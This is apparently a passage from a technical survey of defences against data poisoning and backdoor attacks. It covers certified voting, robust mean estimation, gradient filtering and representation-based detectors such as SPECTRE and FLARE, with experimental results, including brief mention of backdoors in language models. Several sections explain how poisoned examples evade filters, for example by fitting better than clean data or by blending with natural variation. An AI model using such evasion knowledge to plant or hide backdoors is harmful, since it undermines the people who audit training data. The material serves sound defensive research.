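Accuracy falls because each classifier trains on only a small part of the data. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, the vote was right on 70% of test images, and for half of the test images it was both right and certified against nine insertions or deletions. Khaddaj and colleagues' undefended models, which used a different network, were about 87% accurate. With 250 parts, accuracy fell to 56%, and the vote was right and certified against only five changes for half of the test images. Handwritten digits are much easier to learn from a few examples. With 1,200 parts of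 about 50 digits each, accuracy was 96%, and the vote was right and certified against 448 changes for half of the test images.

Certified defences thus assume that the features a classifier needs are common enough in clean data to appear in most parts of the training set. Khaddaj and colleagues consider this unrealistic for real datasets, where many useful features are rare. A better method may not help much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to get a prediction right, then a training set of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned examples. If that is true, voting over separate parts is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as it uses the most data-efficient learner.

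Assuming a limit on how much an attacker alters each example can give stronger guarantees. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, train 1,000 to 10,000 classifiers on random samples of the data with added noise. In a test on telling handwritten 1s from 7s, their method kept a certified accuracy above 45% with 2% of the training set poisoned. An earlier method that added noise without sampling gave no useful certified accuracy beyond 0.5%. The new guarantee assumes that the attacker changes each image by no more than the equivalent of turning one black pixel white. In tests on all ten digits without a trigger, doubling this limit removed nearly all of the method's advantage over sampling without noise.

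In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extend voting to language models. They calculate how many training examples an attacker would have to change to produce a particular harmful output, and certify an agent's tool calls when up to 0.5% of the dataset has been modified. The main obstacle is having to run many models for every answer.

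### Filtering and robust learning are nearly equivalent

Certified defences may make it possible to learn safely without identifying the poison. Manoj and Blum show that, under certain conditions, a method that learns safely can also be used to find the poison.

In their two-class framework, the poisoned examples have wrong labels. The learner now knows every trigger the attacker might use, and none of these triggers changes an input's true label. A classifier's robust loss is the share of examples it misclassifies either as they are or with at least one of these triggers added. Adversarial training tries to minimise this loss on the training data. A backdoor-robust classifier has a low robust loss on new data.

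A good filter keeps nearly all the clean examples and removes enough poison for some classifier to have low robust loss on what remains. If at most a third of the training set is poisoned and there is enough clean data, adversarial training on the filtered set gives a backdoor-robust classifier.

For the other direction, at most a sixth of the set may be poisoned, and somebody has a learning method that produces backdoor-robust classifiers. They can build a filter from it:

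1. Run adversarial training on the whole set, and keep everything if the robust loss is already low.
2. Otherwise, split the set randomly into two halves and train a robust classifier on each.
3. Run each classifier on the half it didn't train on, and remove every example where its answer differs from the label.

A robust classifier is unaffected by the trigger, so it predicts a poisoned input's true label rather than the attacker's. A detector can therefore remove every example whose given label differs from the classifier's prediction. If the classifier is wrong on 2% of both clean and poisoned inputs, then in a set of 9,000 clean examples and 1,000 poisons, the detector removes about 980 poisons and 180 clean examples.

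The equivalence is not quite exact. The error can grow by a constant factor in each conversion. The learning method must also tolerate twice the poisoning rate that the filter handles, partly because a random split can put more poison in one half. Manoj and Blum describe this factor of two as a limitation of their analysis. Finally, the result concerns how much data is enough, and it extends to computing time only if the robust loss can be minimised efficiently.

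With a weak classifier, the same cross-check would flag many clean images. A voting ensemble that is 70% accurate would flag about 30% of them. Khaddaj and colleagues' argument still applies to the theorems, because knowing all the possible triggers is itself a strong assumption about the attack.

### Adversarial training as a warning sign

Under the same assumptions, adversarial training can reveal that a training set contains many poisoned examples, because a robust classifier assigns them different labels. If the robust loss on the training set stays high, the learner rejects the data. If the loss is low, the classifier is safe to use.

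Manoj and Blum tried this on images of handwritten digits. The trigger was a faint "X" in the corner, and the attacker's target label was 0.

| Share of training set poisoned | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, adversarial training | Robust loss on training set, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.09 |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 0.13 |
| 15% | 100% | 1% | 0.24 |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 0.27 |
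| 30% | 100% | 5% | 0.41 |

Adversarial training almost completely blocked the backdoor, and error on normal test digits was between 2% and 6%, compared with 1% to 2% for ordinary training. It is less convincing as a detector. The robust loss rose by roughly the share of poisoned examples, so a poisoning rate of 1% would raise it by about 0.01, but Manoj and Blum's estimate of the loss could be off by about 0.02. Recognising a loss of 0.13 as too high also requires knowing that a clean set would give 0.09.

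## Robust estimation when part of the data is corrupted

Robust statistics, which dates from the 1960s, studies how well one can estimate a quantity such as the mean when some of the data is corrupted. It assumes that the clean data follows a known type of distribution, but that the corrupted data can be anything.

### The contamination model

In the model of the statistician Peter Huber, each example comes from a clean distribution P with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary distribution Q with probability ε. The observed data therefore follows the mixture

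(1 − ε)P + εQ.

The analyst knows what type of distribution P is, such as a bell curve with a known spread, but not where its centre lies, and knows nothing about Q. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) uses a stronger version, in which an attacker looks at all n examples and then replaces up to εn of them with anything. Both versions require ε < 1/2, because a corrupted majority could pass for the clean data unless a few verified examples showed which group was which.

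When a fraction ε of the data is corrupted, no method can guarantee an error in the mean much below ε standard deviations, even with unlimited data. Two bell curves whose centres are about ε standard deviations apart overlap so much that an attacker can add a fraction ε of corrupted data to each and make the two mixtures identical.

### How a small group moves the mean

A single reading of one million among 1,000 ordinary ones moves their average by about 1,000. The median solves this problem in one dimension. If 1% of the values are corrupt and huge, the median moves only to the 50.5th percentile of the clean data, which for a bell curve is 0.013 standard deviations from the centre.

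This doesn't carry over to many dimensions. Suppose each clean example has 10,000 independent coordinates with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical clean example then lies about √10,000 = 100 from the centre. The attacker replaces 1% of the examples with copies of a single point whose coordinates all equal 1. This point is also 100 from the centre, and none of its coordinates is unusual. But the copies move the mean by 0.01 in every coordinate, a total distance of 0.01 × 100 = 1.

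Taking the median of each coordinate is slightly worse here, since each median moves by 0.013, for a total distance of about 1.3. The median still protects against huge values, but its error can grow like ε√d, where d is the number of dimensions. Diakonikolas and Kane note that the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the examples, has the same weakness.

The Tukey median, a point central in every direction, has an error of order ε in any number of dimensions. However, no known algorithm computes it quickly in high dimensions.

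### What a shifted group adds to the variance

The corrupted points in this example are hard to spot individually, but they all lie in the same direction, and this increases the variance along that direction. Suppose a share ε of the data is shifted by Δ along some direction, and both groups have variance σ² around their own centres. With the clean centre at 0, the overall mean is εΔ. The clean group's centre is εΔ from this mean and the shifted group's centre is (1 − ε)Δ from it, so the distance between the groups adds

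(1 − ε)(εΔ)² + ε((1 − ε)Δ)² = ε(1 − ε)Δ²

to the variance. To double the variance, the shift must be σ/√(ε(1 − ε)).

| Corrupted share ε | Shift that doubles the variance | Resulting error in the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3σ | 0.33σ |
| 1% | 10σ | 0.10σ |
| 0.1% | 32σ | 0.03σ |
| 0.00016% | 790σ | 0.001σ |

Analyzing each class separately helps when the poisons are concentrated in one class. For 500 poisons in a single CIFAR-10 class, this reduces the required shift from 10 to 3.3 standard deviations. The last row shows the poisoned share of text in the largest training set that Souly and colleagues used.

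In the example with 10,000 coordinates, the corrupted points lie 100 standard deviations out along the diagonal. They add 0.0099 × 100² = 99 to the variance in that direction, which should be 1, but only about 0.01 to the variance of any single coordinate.

If corrupting a fraction ε of the data moves the mean by m, it adds roughly m²/ε to the variance in that direction. So if no direction has more than λ of extra variance, the corruption can't have moved the mean by more than about √(ελ). With ε = 1% and λ = 0.1, this is about 0.03 standard deviations.

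### The spectral filter

Diakonikolas, Kane and four co-authors turned this into an algorithm in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016). It works as follows:

1. Compute the mean μ of the data and its covariance matrix, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together.
2. Find the direction v in which the data varies most. This is the matrix's top eigenvector.
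3. If the variance along v is close to what clean data would have, stop and return μ.
4. Otherwise, give each example x the score (v·(x − μ))², its squared distance from the mean along v.
5. Remove or downweight examples with high scores, and go back to step 1.

There are several ways to carry out step 5. If the clean data follows a bell curve, one can calculate how many clean examples should lie beyond any given distance, find a distance beyond which there are several times more examples than that, and remove them all. At most a third of the removed examples are then clean. One can also draw a random threshold between zero and the highest score and remove every example that scores above it, or reduce each example's weight in proportion to its score.

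These methods all rely on corrupted examples causing most of the extra variance, and so having most of the highest scores. Removing the highest-scoring examples also discards some clean ones, but leaves the data cleaner overall. The removal is repeated because corrupted examples may be shifted in several directions, and removing one group can reveal another.

The error of the final mean doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. Diakonikolas and Kane give these guarantees, which leave out constant factors:

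| Assumption about the clean data | Error in the mean | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Variance 1 in every direction, tails no heavier than a bell curve's | ε√log(1/ε) | d/ε² |
| Variance at most σ² in every direction | σ√ε | about d/ε |

For ε = 1%, the formulas give errors of about 0.02 and 0.1σ, compared with 1.3 for the coordinate-wise median in the example above. But with 10,000 dimensions, the required sample size of d/ε² is 100 million, far more than the 50,000 examples in CIFAR-10.

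Both guarantees require the clean data to be stable, meaning that removing any fraction ε of it barely changes its mean or variance in any direction. Data with small, distinctive groups isn't stable. A natural group that makes up 1% of the data and lies 10 standard deviations from the rest doubles the variance, just as a group of poisons would, and the filter would remove it. Khaddaj and colleagues' objection applies here too, because nobody knows what variance clean photographs should have in each direction.

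The filter stops once the remaining corrupted examples can't shift the mean much, which can be well before it has removed all of them. Corrupted points scattered in random directions may be impossible to tell from clean ones, but their effects on the mean largely cancel, so the filter can leave them in.

Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE apply the same idea to a network's representations. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, the approach is most natural when the poisoned examples share a direction that clean examples of the same class lack.

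### SEVER: filtering gradients

Training a model relies on a mean, the average of the examples' gradients. An example's gradient is a list of numbers showing how the model's loss on that example changes with each weight. Training adjusts the weights until the average gradient is close to zero. If corrupted examples distort this average, training stops at the wrong weights.

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) applies the spectral filter to these gradients. It trains a model in the usual way, computes every example's gradient at the final weights and subtracts the average. It then finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, removes the examples that lie furthest along it, and retrains, repeating these steps until the filter removes nothing.

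Suppose the clean gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction. With probability at least 9/10, SEVER then returns weights at which the average gradient on clean data is within order σ√ε of zero, regardless of the number of weights. If the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped), these weights are also close to the best possible. The loss functions of neural networks are usually not convex, so their weights may be far from the best.

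One test used 4,137 Enron emails and a linear spam classifier, which had an error of 3% without corruption. The attacks came from *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), which studied data sanitisation, the removal of anomalous examples before training. It found that attacks designed to evade these defences could defeat a broad range of them.

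With 1% corruption, SEVER's worst error was 7.3%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the other defences. With 3% corruption, its worst error rose to 13.5%. The classifier had labelled some corrupted emails as the attacker wanted, so their gradients were zero and SEVER couldn't detect them. After SEVER removed other corrupted emails, these no longer fitted the model and their scores rose. Adding a third round of removal reduced the error to at most 7.4% on the six attacks that SEVER had handled poorly.

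These results slightly overstate how well all the defences work. Each defence removed a fixed share of the examples in every round instead of using the stopping rule from the theory. The researchers set this share from the true corruption rate, which someone cleaning real data wouldn't know.

Later work has adapted gradient filtering to language models. *GradSentry* (2026) scores each fine-tuning example by the spectrum of its own gradient, and it detected every poisoned example in its tests, at poisoning rates from 1% to 90%.

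### Trimmed loss

A simpler way to make training robust is to ignore the examples that the model fits worst. Given n examples and a share α to keep, the trimmed-loss estimator looks for the weights θ and the set S of αn examples that together give the lowest total loss:

minimise, over θ and S with |S| = αn, the sum of loss(θ; x, y) over all (x, y) in S.

Trying every possible set is infeasible, so Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, alternate between training a model and selecting the αn examples with the lowest loss, which they use to train the next model.

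They prove that this works for linear models and some closely related models, as long as enough of the data is clean and α is below the clean share. For linear models, the distance to the correct weights at least halves in each round, apart from a term due to noise. But the proof covers only errors in the outputs y, whereas a trigger changes the input x.

The experiments also compare random label errors with systematic ones, which always change one class to the same other class. The table shows test accuracy on a small set of handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10.

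| Data and errors | Ordinary training | Trimmed loss | Training on the clean examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 50% random | 88.6% | 90.2% | 92.1% |
| Digits, 40% systematic | 66.7% | 85.0% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% random | 64.7% | 82.5% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% systematic | 62.0% | 81.0% | 90.1% |

On the digits, systematic errors at a 40% rate did far more damage than random errors at 50%. Trimming undid much of the damage in both systematic cases, but Shen and Sanghavi set α using the true share of clean examples. SEVER's tests also used the true corruption rate.

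They also tested a backdoor on CIFAR-10. They added a small mark to images from one class and relabelled them as a second class, so that the marked images made up 5% of the second class. After ordinary training, the attack success rate was between 96% and 98%. Trimming with α = 0.98 reduced it to between 0.1% and 1.3%, and accuracy on normal images hardly changed.

This worked because they stopped training early in the first four rounds, before the network had fitted the marked pictures well. They report that the results were poor without early stopping.

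### When the poison fits better than the clean data

Without early stopping, poisoned pictures can end up with a lower loss than clean ones, as in the earlier three-pixel example with a white-pixel trigger and backdoored weights (1, −1, 5). Suppose training uses the logistic loss, ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the score in favour of the given label. Clean pictures have s between 0 and 1, so their loss is at least 0.31. Poisoned pictures have s of at least 4, so their loss is at most 0.02.

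The model has a lower loss on every poisoned picture than on any clean one, so trimming would remove only clean pictures. SEVER would also have trouble detecting the poisoned pictures, because examples with such a low loss have tiny gradients.

Applying the spectral filter to the pixels doesn't help either. If the first two pixels vary evenly between 0 and 1, each has a variance of 0.083. With 1% of the pictures poisoned, the third pixel has a variance of only 0.01, so it isn't the direction of largest variance. Someone who knew that this pixel never varies in clean pictures could easily spot the poison, but that requires knowing the clean covariance.

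### Why low average error doesn't rule out a backdoor

When SEVER or trimmed loss meets its guarantee, it produces a model with low average loss on clean data, or at least one whose average clean gradient is close to zero. These averages give no weight to triggered inputs, which don't occur in the clean distribution. For example, the weights (1, −1, 0) and (1, −1, 5) have the same loss and gradient on every clean picture, so any such guarantee that holds for one also holds for the other.

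*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a model's error on clean data can stay within a fixed bound while a backdoor is present. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, analysed linear classifiers and found that accuracy on clean data even increases as the trigger in the poisoned training examples gets stronger. Poisons with a strong trigger are easy to classify, so fitting them distorts the rest of the model less. Clean accuracy also increased with trigger strength in a neural network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the data poisoned.

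The guarantees also imply that a small corrupted share of the data is nearly harmless, since their error bounds shrink towards zero as that share, ε, does. But a backdoor often depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share, so if the dataset grows while that number stays fixed, the error bound improves but the backdoor may keep working.

For the same reason, a filter can still fail after removing nearly all the poison, even though that would be an excellent result by the standards of robust estimation. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) removed 99% of the poisoned recordings, which left 54. A few dozen were enough to raise the attack success rate sharply, while accuracy on normal recordings stayed at about 94.7%.

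### Recent results on structured corruption

Huber's model allows the corrupted data to be anything, which is unnecessarily pessimistic for systematic errors. Recent work studies mean-shift contamination, in which each corrupted example is a clean example shifted by some amount. This describes a sensor that adds 20 degrees to some of its readings, and also a fixed trigger added to randomly chosen pictures, at least if one ignores the labels.

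With this structure, the error can be made as small as desired with enough data, whereas in Huber's model it can't fall much below ε however much data there is. Every observation is a centre plus random noise, and at least a fraction 1 − ε of them share the same centre, the true mean. If the shape of the noise is known, one can mathematically undo its blurring effect and find this common centre.

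Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination*, gave the first efficient algorithm for Gaussian noise in d dimensions, and it tolerates up to 49% corruption. For an error of at most a, it needs roughly d/a² examples plus a number that grows exponentially in 1/a². Halving a quadruples the exponent, and no algorithm can avoid this kind of exponential growth.

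The number of examples needed depends heavily on the type of noise, as Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026) show in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination*. For Laplace noise, which has a sharp peak at its centre, this number grows only as a power of 1/a. For some very smooth noise, arbitrary accuracy is impossible. *Learning Mixture Models via Efficient High-dimensional Sparse Fourier Transforms* (2026) finds the same contrast between Laplace and bell-curve noise in a closely related model.

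These results confirm that predictable corruption is easier to handle in principle, but they don't yet provide a backdoor detector. The methods estimate a mean rather than identify the corrupted examples, and they require the exact distribution of the noise, which nobody knows for photographs or text.

Theoretical work aimed directly at backdoors replaces this assumption with others. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, 2024) describes ways to remove a backdoor without detecting it, provided that the true labels follow a sufficiently simple mathematical pattern. The methods build on random self-reducibility. For example, if f is a linear function, then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. Choosing r at random gives the answer for x without showing the model x itself, so a trigger in x cannot activate the backdoor. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) obtains backdoor mitigation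 when the uncorrupted classifier is linear or a low-degree polynomial, which an image classifier is not.

Proven detection rates require other knowledge about the data or the trigger. *RPP* (2026) guarantees detection for triggers within a certain size range and uses a separate calibration set to choose its threshold. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) proves a bound that applies when the data source was clean at some earlier time, so new data can be compared with old data.

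## Outliers in a network's representations

A trigger of a few pixels barely shows among everything else that varies in photographs, so the spectral filter works poorly on raw pictures. Many detectors therefore look at a network's representations instead. They share a basic recipe:

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset, including any poison.
2. Run every training example through it and record the representation, usually at a late layer.
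3. Sort the representations by label.
4. Within each label, look for a minority that lies apart from the rest.

Defenders deliberately train a network on the poisoned data, because a network that has learned to label a truck with a white pixel "deer" has to react strongly to that pixel, and the reaction shows up in its representations. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) compared clustering raw images with clustering representations on handwritten digits, with 10% of each class poisoned. Clustering the raw images distinguished poisoned from clean examples with 58.6% accuracy, compared with 99.97% for the representations.

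Checking each label's examples separately makes the poison a larger share of the group that contains it. If an attacker relabels 500 CIFAR-10 images from other classes as "deer", those images make up 1% of the dataset but 9% of the images labelled "deer". Separating the labels also keeps the differences between deer, trucks and frogs from hiding the differences between poisoned and clean images.

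### Activation Clustering

Chen and colleagues' method takes each example's representation from the last hidden layer and compresses it to ten numbers, because distances become less informative in high dimensions. It then runs k-means with two clusters on each class. K-means places two centres, assigns every point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

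K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so a further test has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues tried three:

- **Size.** Clean classes usually split about evenly, and at worst 70/30. The user states the largest share of a class that an attacker could have poisoned, and the method flags any cluster smaller than that.
- **Silhouette score.** For each point, let a be its average distance to its own cluster and b its average distance to the other one. The score is (b − a)/max(a, b), averaged over all points, and a high value means that the clusters are well separated. Poisoned classes scored between 0.09 and 0.33 and clean ones between 0.07 and 0.11, so the ranges overlap.
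- **Retraining.** Train a new network without the suspect cluster and let it classify the images left out. Divide the number that get their given label by the number that get the most common other label. A ratio below 1 suggests poison.

Retraining worked best. Every poisoned cluster had a ratio of 0.13 or less, and every clean one had at least 3.5. But it requires an extra training run and relies on the poisoned examples having wrong labels. In a clean-label attack, the new network may well give the poisoned images their correct label, so the cluster would pass as clean.

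The method also separated poison from clean data perfectly on traffic signs and film reviews. In all these tests, however, poison made up roughly a tenth or more of the class.

### Spectral Signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, replaced clustering with one round of the spectral filter on the representations of each class. As before, the score is an example's squared distance from the average along v, the direction in which the class varies most. The user supplies an upper bound m on the number of poisons, and the method removes the 1.5m highest-scoring examples from each class. It removes more than m because some clean examples will outrank some poisons. The user then trains a new network on the remaining examples.

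In one test, the poisons were images of aeroplanes with a grey pixel, labelled "bird". The top singular value, which measures the spread along v, was 1,194 for the clean bird images and rose to 1,613 once the poisons were added. The second-largest value was then 1,207, close to the old maximum. This suggests that the poisons had created a new direction of greatest spread, which the method looks for.

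Tran and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition for this to work. Suppose a fraction ε of the class is poisoned, and the clean and poisoned groups each have variance at most σ² in every direction. If the groups' centres are at least √(6/ε) · σ apart, some threshold on the distance from the mean along v puts less than a fraction ε of each group on the wrong side. With 9% poison, the required distance between centres is about 8σ.

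In the 16 main experiments on CIFAR-10, which used 250 or 500 poisoned images, the method removed all of them in 9 experiments and left at most 57 in the others. After retraining, the attack success rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of computer code, where attacks reached a 100% success rate with 1% of the data poisoned.

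### SPECTRE

Like the spectral filter in the three-pixel example, Spectral Signatures fails if the class varies more in some other direction than in the one that separates poisoned examples from clean ones. Suppose the representations of clean deer have a standard deviation of 10 in direction A and 1 in direction B, and 5% of the class is poison shifted by 10 in direction B. The poison raises the variance in B from 1 to 5.75, but the variance in A is 100, so the method scores examples along A, where poisoned and clean ones look alike.

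*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found that this is common in real data. To correct for it, the method rescales the representations so that clean data would vary equally in every direction. In the example, the variance in A becomes 1 and the variance in B stays at 5.75, so B becomes the top direction.

The rescaling needs the covariance of the clean data, which nobody can compute directly without knowing which examples are clean. The ordinary covariance of the whole class already includes the poison, and using it would shrink the poison's shift in B from 10 standard deviations to about 4. SPECTRE therefore uses the robust estimators from the previous section. It works as follows:

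1. Project the representations, which have 4,096 dimensions, onto the k directions of largest variance. Estimating a covariance robustly takes on the order of d²/ε² examples in d dimensions, and a CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean data robustly, and rescale all the examples by them.
3. Score each rescaled example h by hᵀQh / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(S − I)/(‖S‖ − 1)), S is the covariance after rescaling, and α = 4.
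4. Remove 1.5 times the assumed number of poisons, taking the highest scores.

In step 3, α sets how strongly the score favours the top direction. With α = 0, the score is the example's squared length divided by k, which treats all directions alike. As α grows, the score approaches the squared distance along the top direction alone. A value in between helps because some attacks spread their signal over several directions.

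The user must supply the poison fraction but not the target class or k. For each class and each k, the method removes the examples it suspects, rescales the whole class by the covariance of the remaining examples, and computes the average score. A high average suggests that the removed examples were poison, so the method picks the class and k with the highest average. It found the target class in every test where the attack success rate had been above 33%.

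The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 for a one-pixel trigger, after removing images and retraining. The k-means method had an advantage in this comparison because Hayase and colleagues specified which cluster to remove images from.

| Poisons | No defence | Spectral Signatures | K-means | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94% | 0.4% | 82% | 0% |
| 250 | 89% | 88% | 90% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 63% | 83% | 84% | 0% |

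With 125 poisoned images, Spectral Signatures made the backdoor stronger because it removed clean deer images and left the poisoned ones, which then made up a larger share of the class.

The robust covariance accounts for much of SPECTRE's advantage. SPECTRE removed 248 of 250 images that had a faint wave pattern as the trigger. It removed only 105 with the ordinary covariance and 2 without rescaling.

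### Clusters of uneven size: CCA-UD

SPECTRE still needs an estimate of how much of the training data is poisoned. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2023) presents CCA-UD, which doesn't need this estimate but requires a small clean reference set with examples of every class.

CCA-UD reduces the representations of each class to two dimensions and groups them by density. A point belongs to the core of a cluster if at least 20 points, including itself, lie within a fixed distance of it. Overlapping neighbourhoods merge into one cluster. The number of clusters depends on the data, so a clean class can form five clusters and a small group of poisoned examples can form its own.

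To test a cluster, the method computes its average representation and subtracts the average for clean reference images of the same class. If the cluster is poisoned, the difference should contain the trigger's effect on the representation. The method adds this difference to the representations of clean images from other classes. If the network then assigns nearly all of them to the cluster's class, the method flags the cluster. The test doesn't depend on poisoned images being mislabelled, so it also works for clean-label attacks.

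Guo and colleagues compared it with Activation Clustering on handwritten digits, using a small square as the trigger. The numbers below are the area under the curve, which is the chance that a detector ranks a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one from the same class.

| Poisoned share of the class | Activation Clustering | CCA-UD |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| 9.6% | 0.76 | 0.999 |
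| 18.6% | 0.997 | 1.00 |
| 55% | 0.001 | 1.00 |

Activation Clustering is little better than guessing when 2.5% of a class's images are poisoned, because k-means tends to produce clusters of similar size. At 55%, it mislabels almost every image, because it flags the smaller cluster as poisoned and that cluster now contains the clean images.

### Combining layers: FLARE

All these methods normally look at one layer. Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) argue in *FLARE* that the best layer depends on the attack. They studied attacks that relabel each triggered image as the next class in the list, and others that give it a random label. When the trigger was a small patch and the attack used next-class labels, poisoned and clean images were separate in the shallow and middle layers but mixed in the deep ones.

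FLARE uses values from every layer of the network. Each filter in an image network produces a grid of values, and FLARE keeps the most unusual value in each grid, judged by the mean and variance recorded during training. It joins these values into one list per image and clusters the whole dataset without first separating the images by label.

Without that sorting, the ordinary classes could form separate clusters, so FLARE drops the deepest layers one at a time until the clean images of all classes form a single group. It then splits the data into two clusters and flags the one that stays whole over the wider range of density thresholds. Poisoned images share a trigger, so they should form the tighter cluster.

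FLARE doesn't require clean examples or knowing how many examples are poisoned. On CIFAR-10, it found more than 95% of the poisoned images in 21 of 22 attacks and 81% in the other, and it never flagged more than 0.3% of the clean images. Activation Clustering found at least 90% of the poisoned images in six of the eight attacks with a single target class, but less than 1% in each of the 14 attacks without one.

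These tests used 5,000 poisons, or 10% of the dataset, ten times as many as in the "deer" example. In the clean-label test, this apparently meant poisoning every image of the target class. The network's accuracy was 84% before removal and 85% after, compared with 94% for a network trained on clean data. Losing one class in ten would be expected to lower accuracy by about that much. Activation Clustering found none of these poisons, since sorting by label can't help when a class contains no clean images for comparison.

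FLARE also depends on a threshold for deciding when the clean images form a cohesive group. Thresholds of 0.01 and 0.03 worked as well as the default of 0.02, but at 0.04 the false positive rate for the clean-label attack jumped to 34%.

### What happens when there is no poison

Qi, Xie and colleagues (*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, 2022) and Hou and colleagues both ran several detectors on unpoisoned CIFAR-10. The table combines their results with Guo and colleagues' results for CCA-UD.

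| Method | What the user supplies | Share of an unpoisoned dataset flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | A rule for judging clusters | 0% (Qi and colleagues) or 7.3% (Hou and colleagues) on CIFAR-10 |
| Spectral Signatures | An upper bound on the number of poisons | 15% on CIFAR-10 |
| SPECTRE | The poison fraction | 1.5% on CIFAR-10 |
| CCA-UD | A clean reference set and a target false positive rate | About 5% on digits, 8% on traffic signs |
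| FLARE | A stability threshold | 0.01% on CIFAR-10, 2.9% on Tiny ImageNet |

Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE remove a fixed quota of images regardless of the data. The figures in the table assume 500 poisons, which gives a quota of 750 images. Spectral Signatures removes that many from each of the ten classes, while SPECTRE removes them only from the class it flags as the target. Retraining without the removed images lowered accuracy only slightly, from 92.0% with the full dataset to 90.9% for Spectral Signatures and 91.6% for SPECTRE.

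CCA-UD's figures also depend on its settings, because Guo and colleagues chose its threshold to give a false positive rate of about 5%. FLARE always splits the data in two and flags one part, so its result depends on that part being tiny when the data is clean. The two figures for Activation Clustering presumably come from different rules for judging clusters. A list of suspects from most of these methods is therefore not evidence of an attack.

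### How often poisons lie apart

All five methods assume latent separability in some form. Qi and colleagues tested this assumption against six standard attacks on CIFAR-10, each using 150 poisoned images. In a dirty-label attack, that is about 3% of the target class. The table shows how well separated the poisoned and clean images were and what share of the poisoned images each method removed.

| Attack | Silhouette score | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures | SPECTRE |
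|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.47 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Trigger tailored to each image (Dynamic) | 0.44 | 31% | 88% | 99.8% |
| Clean-label | 0.40 | 33% | 94% | 100% |
| Trigger tailored to each image (ISSBA) | 0.39 | 0% | 64% | 100% |
| Trigger that works on one class only | 0.29 | 33% | 63% | 100% |
| Faint pattern over the whole image | 0.26 | 0% | 54% | 96% |

Activation Clustering often failed even when the poisoned examples were separated from the clean ones. Its results are averaged over three runs, so values near a third suggest that it found nearly all the poison in one run and none in the other two. SPECTRE's results are a best case. It lost about 0.2% of the clean images, as one would expect if it was given the true number of poisoned images and removed 225 images.

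Abbasi and colleagues write that classical data cleaning struggles with triggers tailored to each image, which is true here of Activation Clustering but not of SPECTRE. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 doesn't separate well in the representations. Yet SPECTRE removed nearly all such poisoned examples after rescaling the representations, so how well poisoned examples separate from clean ones depends partly on how distance is measured.

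Qi and colleagues designed attacks that made poisoned and clean examples mix in the network's representations while the backdoor still worked. They tested four detectors, including SPECTRE, against these attacks, and none removed more than about 13% of the poisoned examples.

### Variation within a class

Even without such an attack, ordinary variation within a class can hide a few poisoned images. Suppose half of the deer pictures show forest and half show snow, and the centres of these two groups are 4 units apart in the representations. Another 2% of the class is poisoned and lies 10 units from the rest in a different direction. K-means looks for the split that most reduces the total squared distance to the centres. Splitting off a share p of the images, centred a distance Δ from the rest, reduces this total by p(1 − p)Δ² per image. That is 0.25 × 16 = 4 for forest and snow, but only 0.02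 × 0.98 × 100 ≈ 2 for the poison. K-means therefore separates forest from snow, even though the poison is much further away.

Natural groups in clean data can also look like poison. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) computed silhouette scores for sets of clean images and for sets that also contained images with a trigger. Many clean sets scored at least as high as the most suspicious mixed sets. Guo and colleagues also found that clean classes break up into several clusters, so CCA-UD tests both whether a cluster is separate from the rest and how it affects the network's answers.

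In some early experiments, detection still worked well when a class contained several kinds of image. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s, and their method still separated poisoned from clean images with 99.9% accuracy. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into "pets" and missed at most six poisoned images in any test. Chen and colleagues suggest that a network need not distinguish 7s from 8s if both have the same label, but must still distinguish 7s from 4s.

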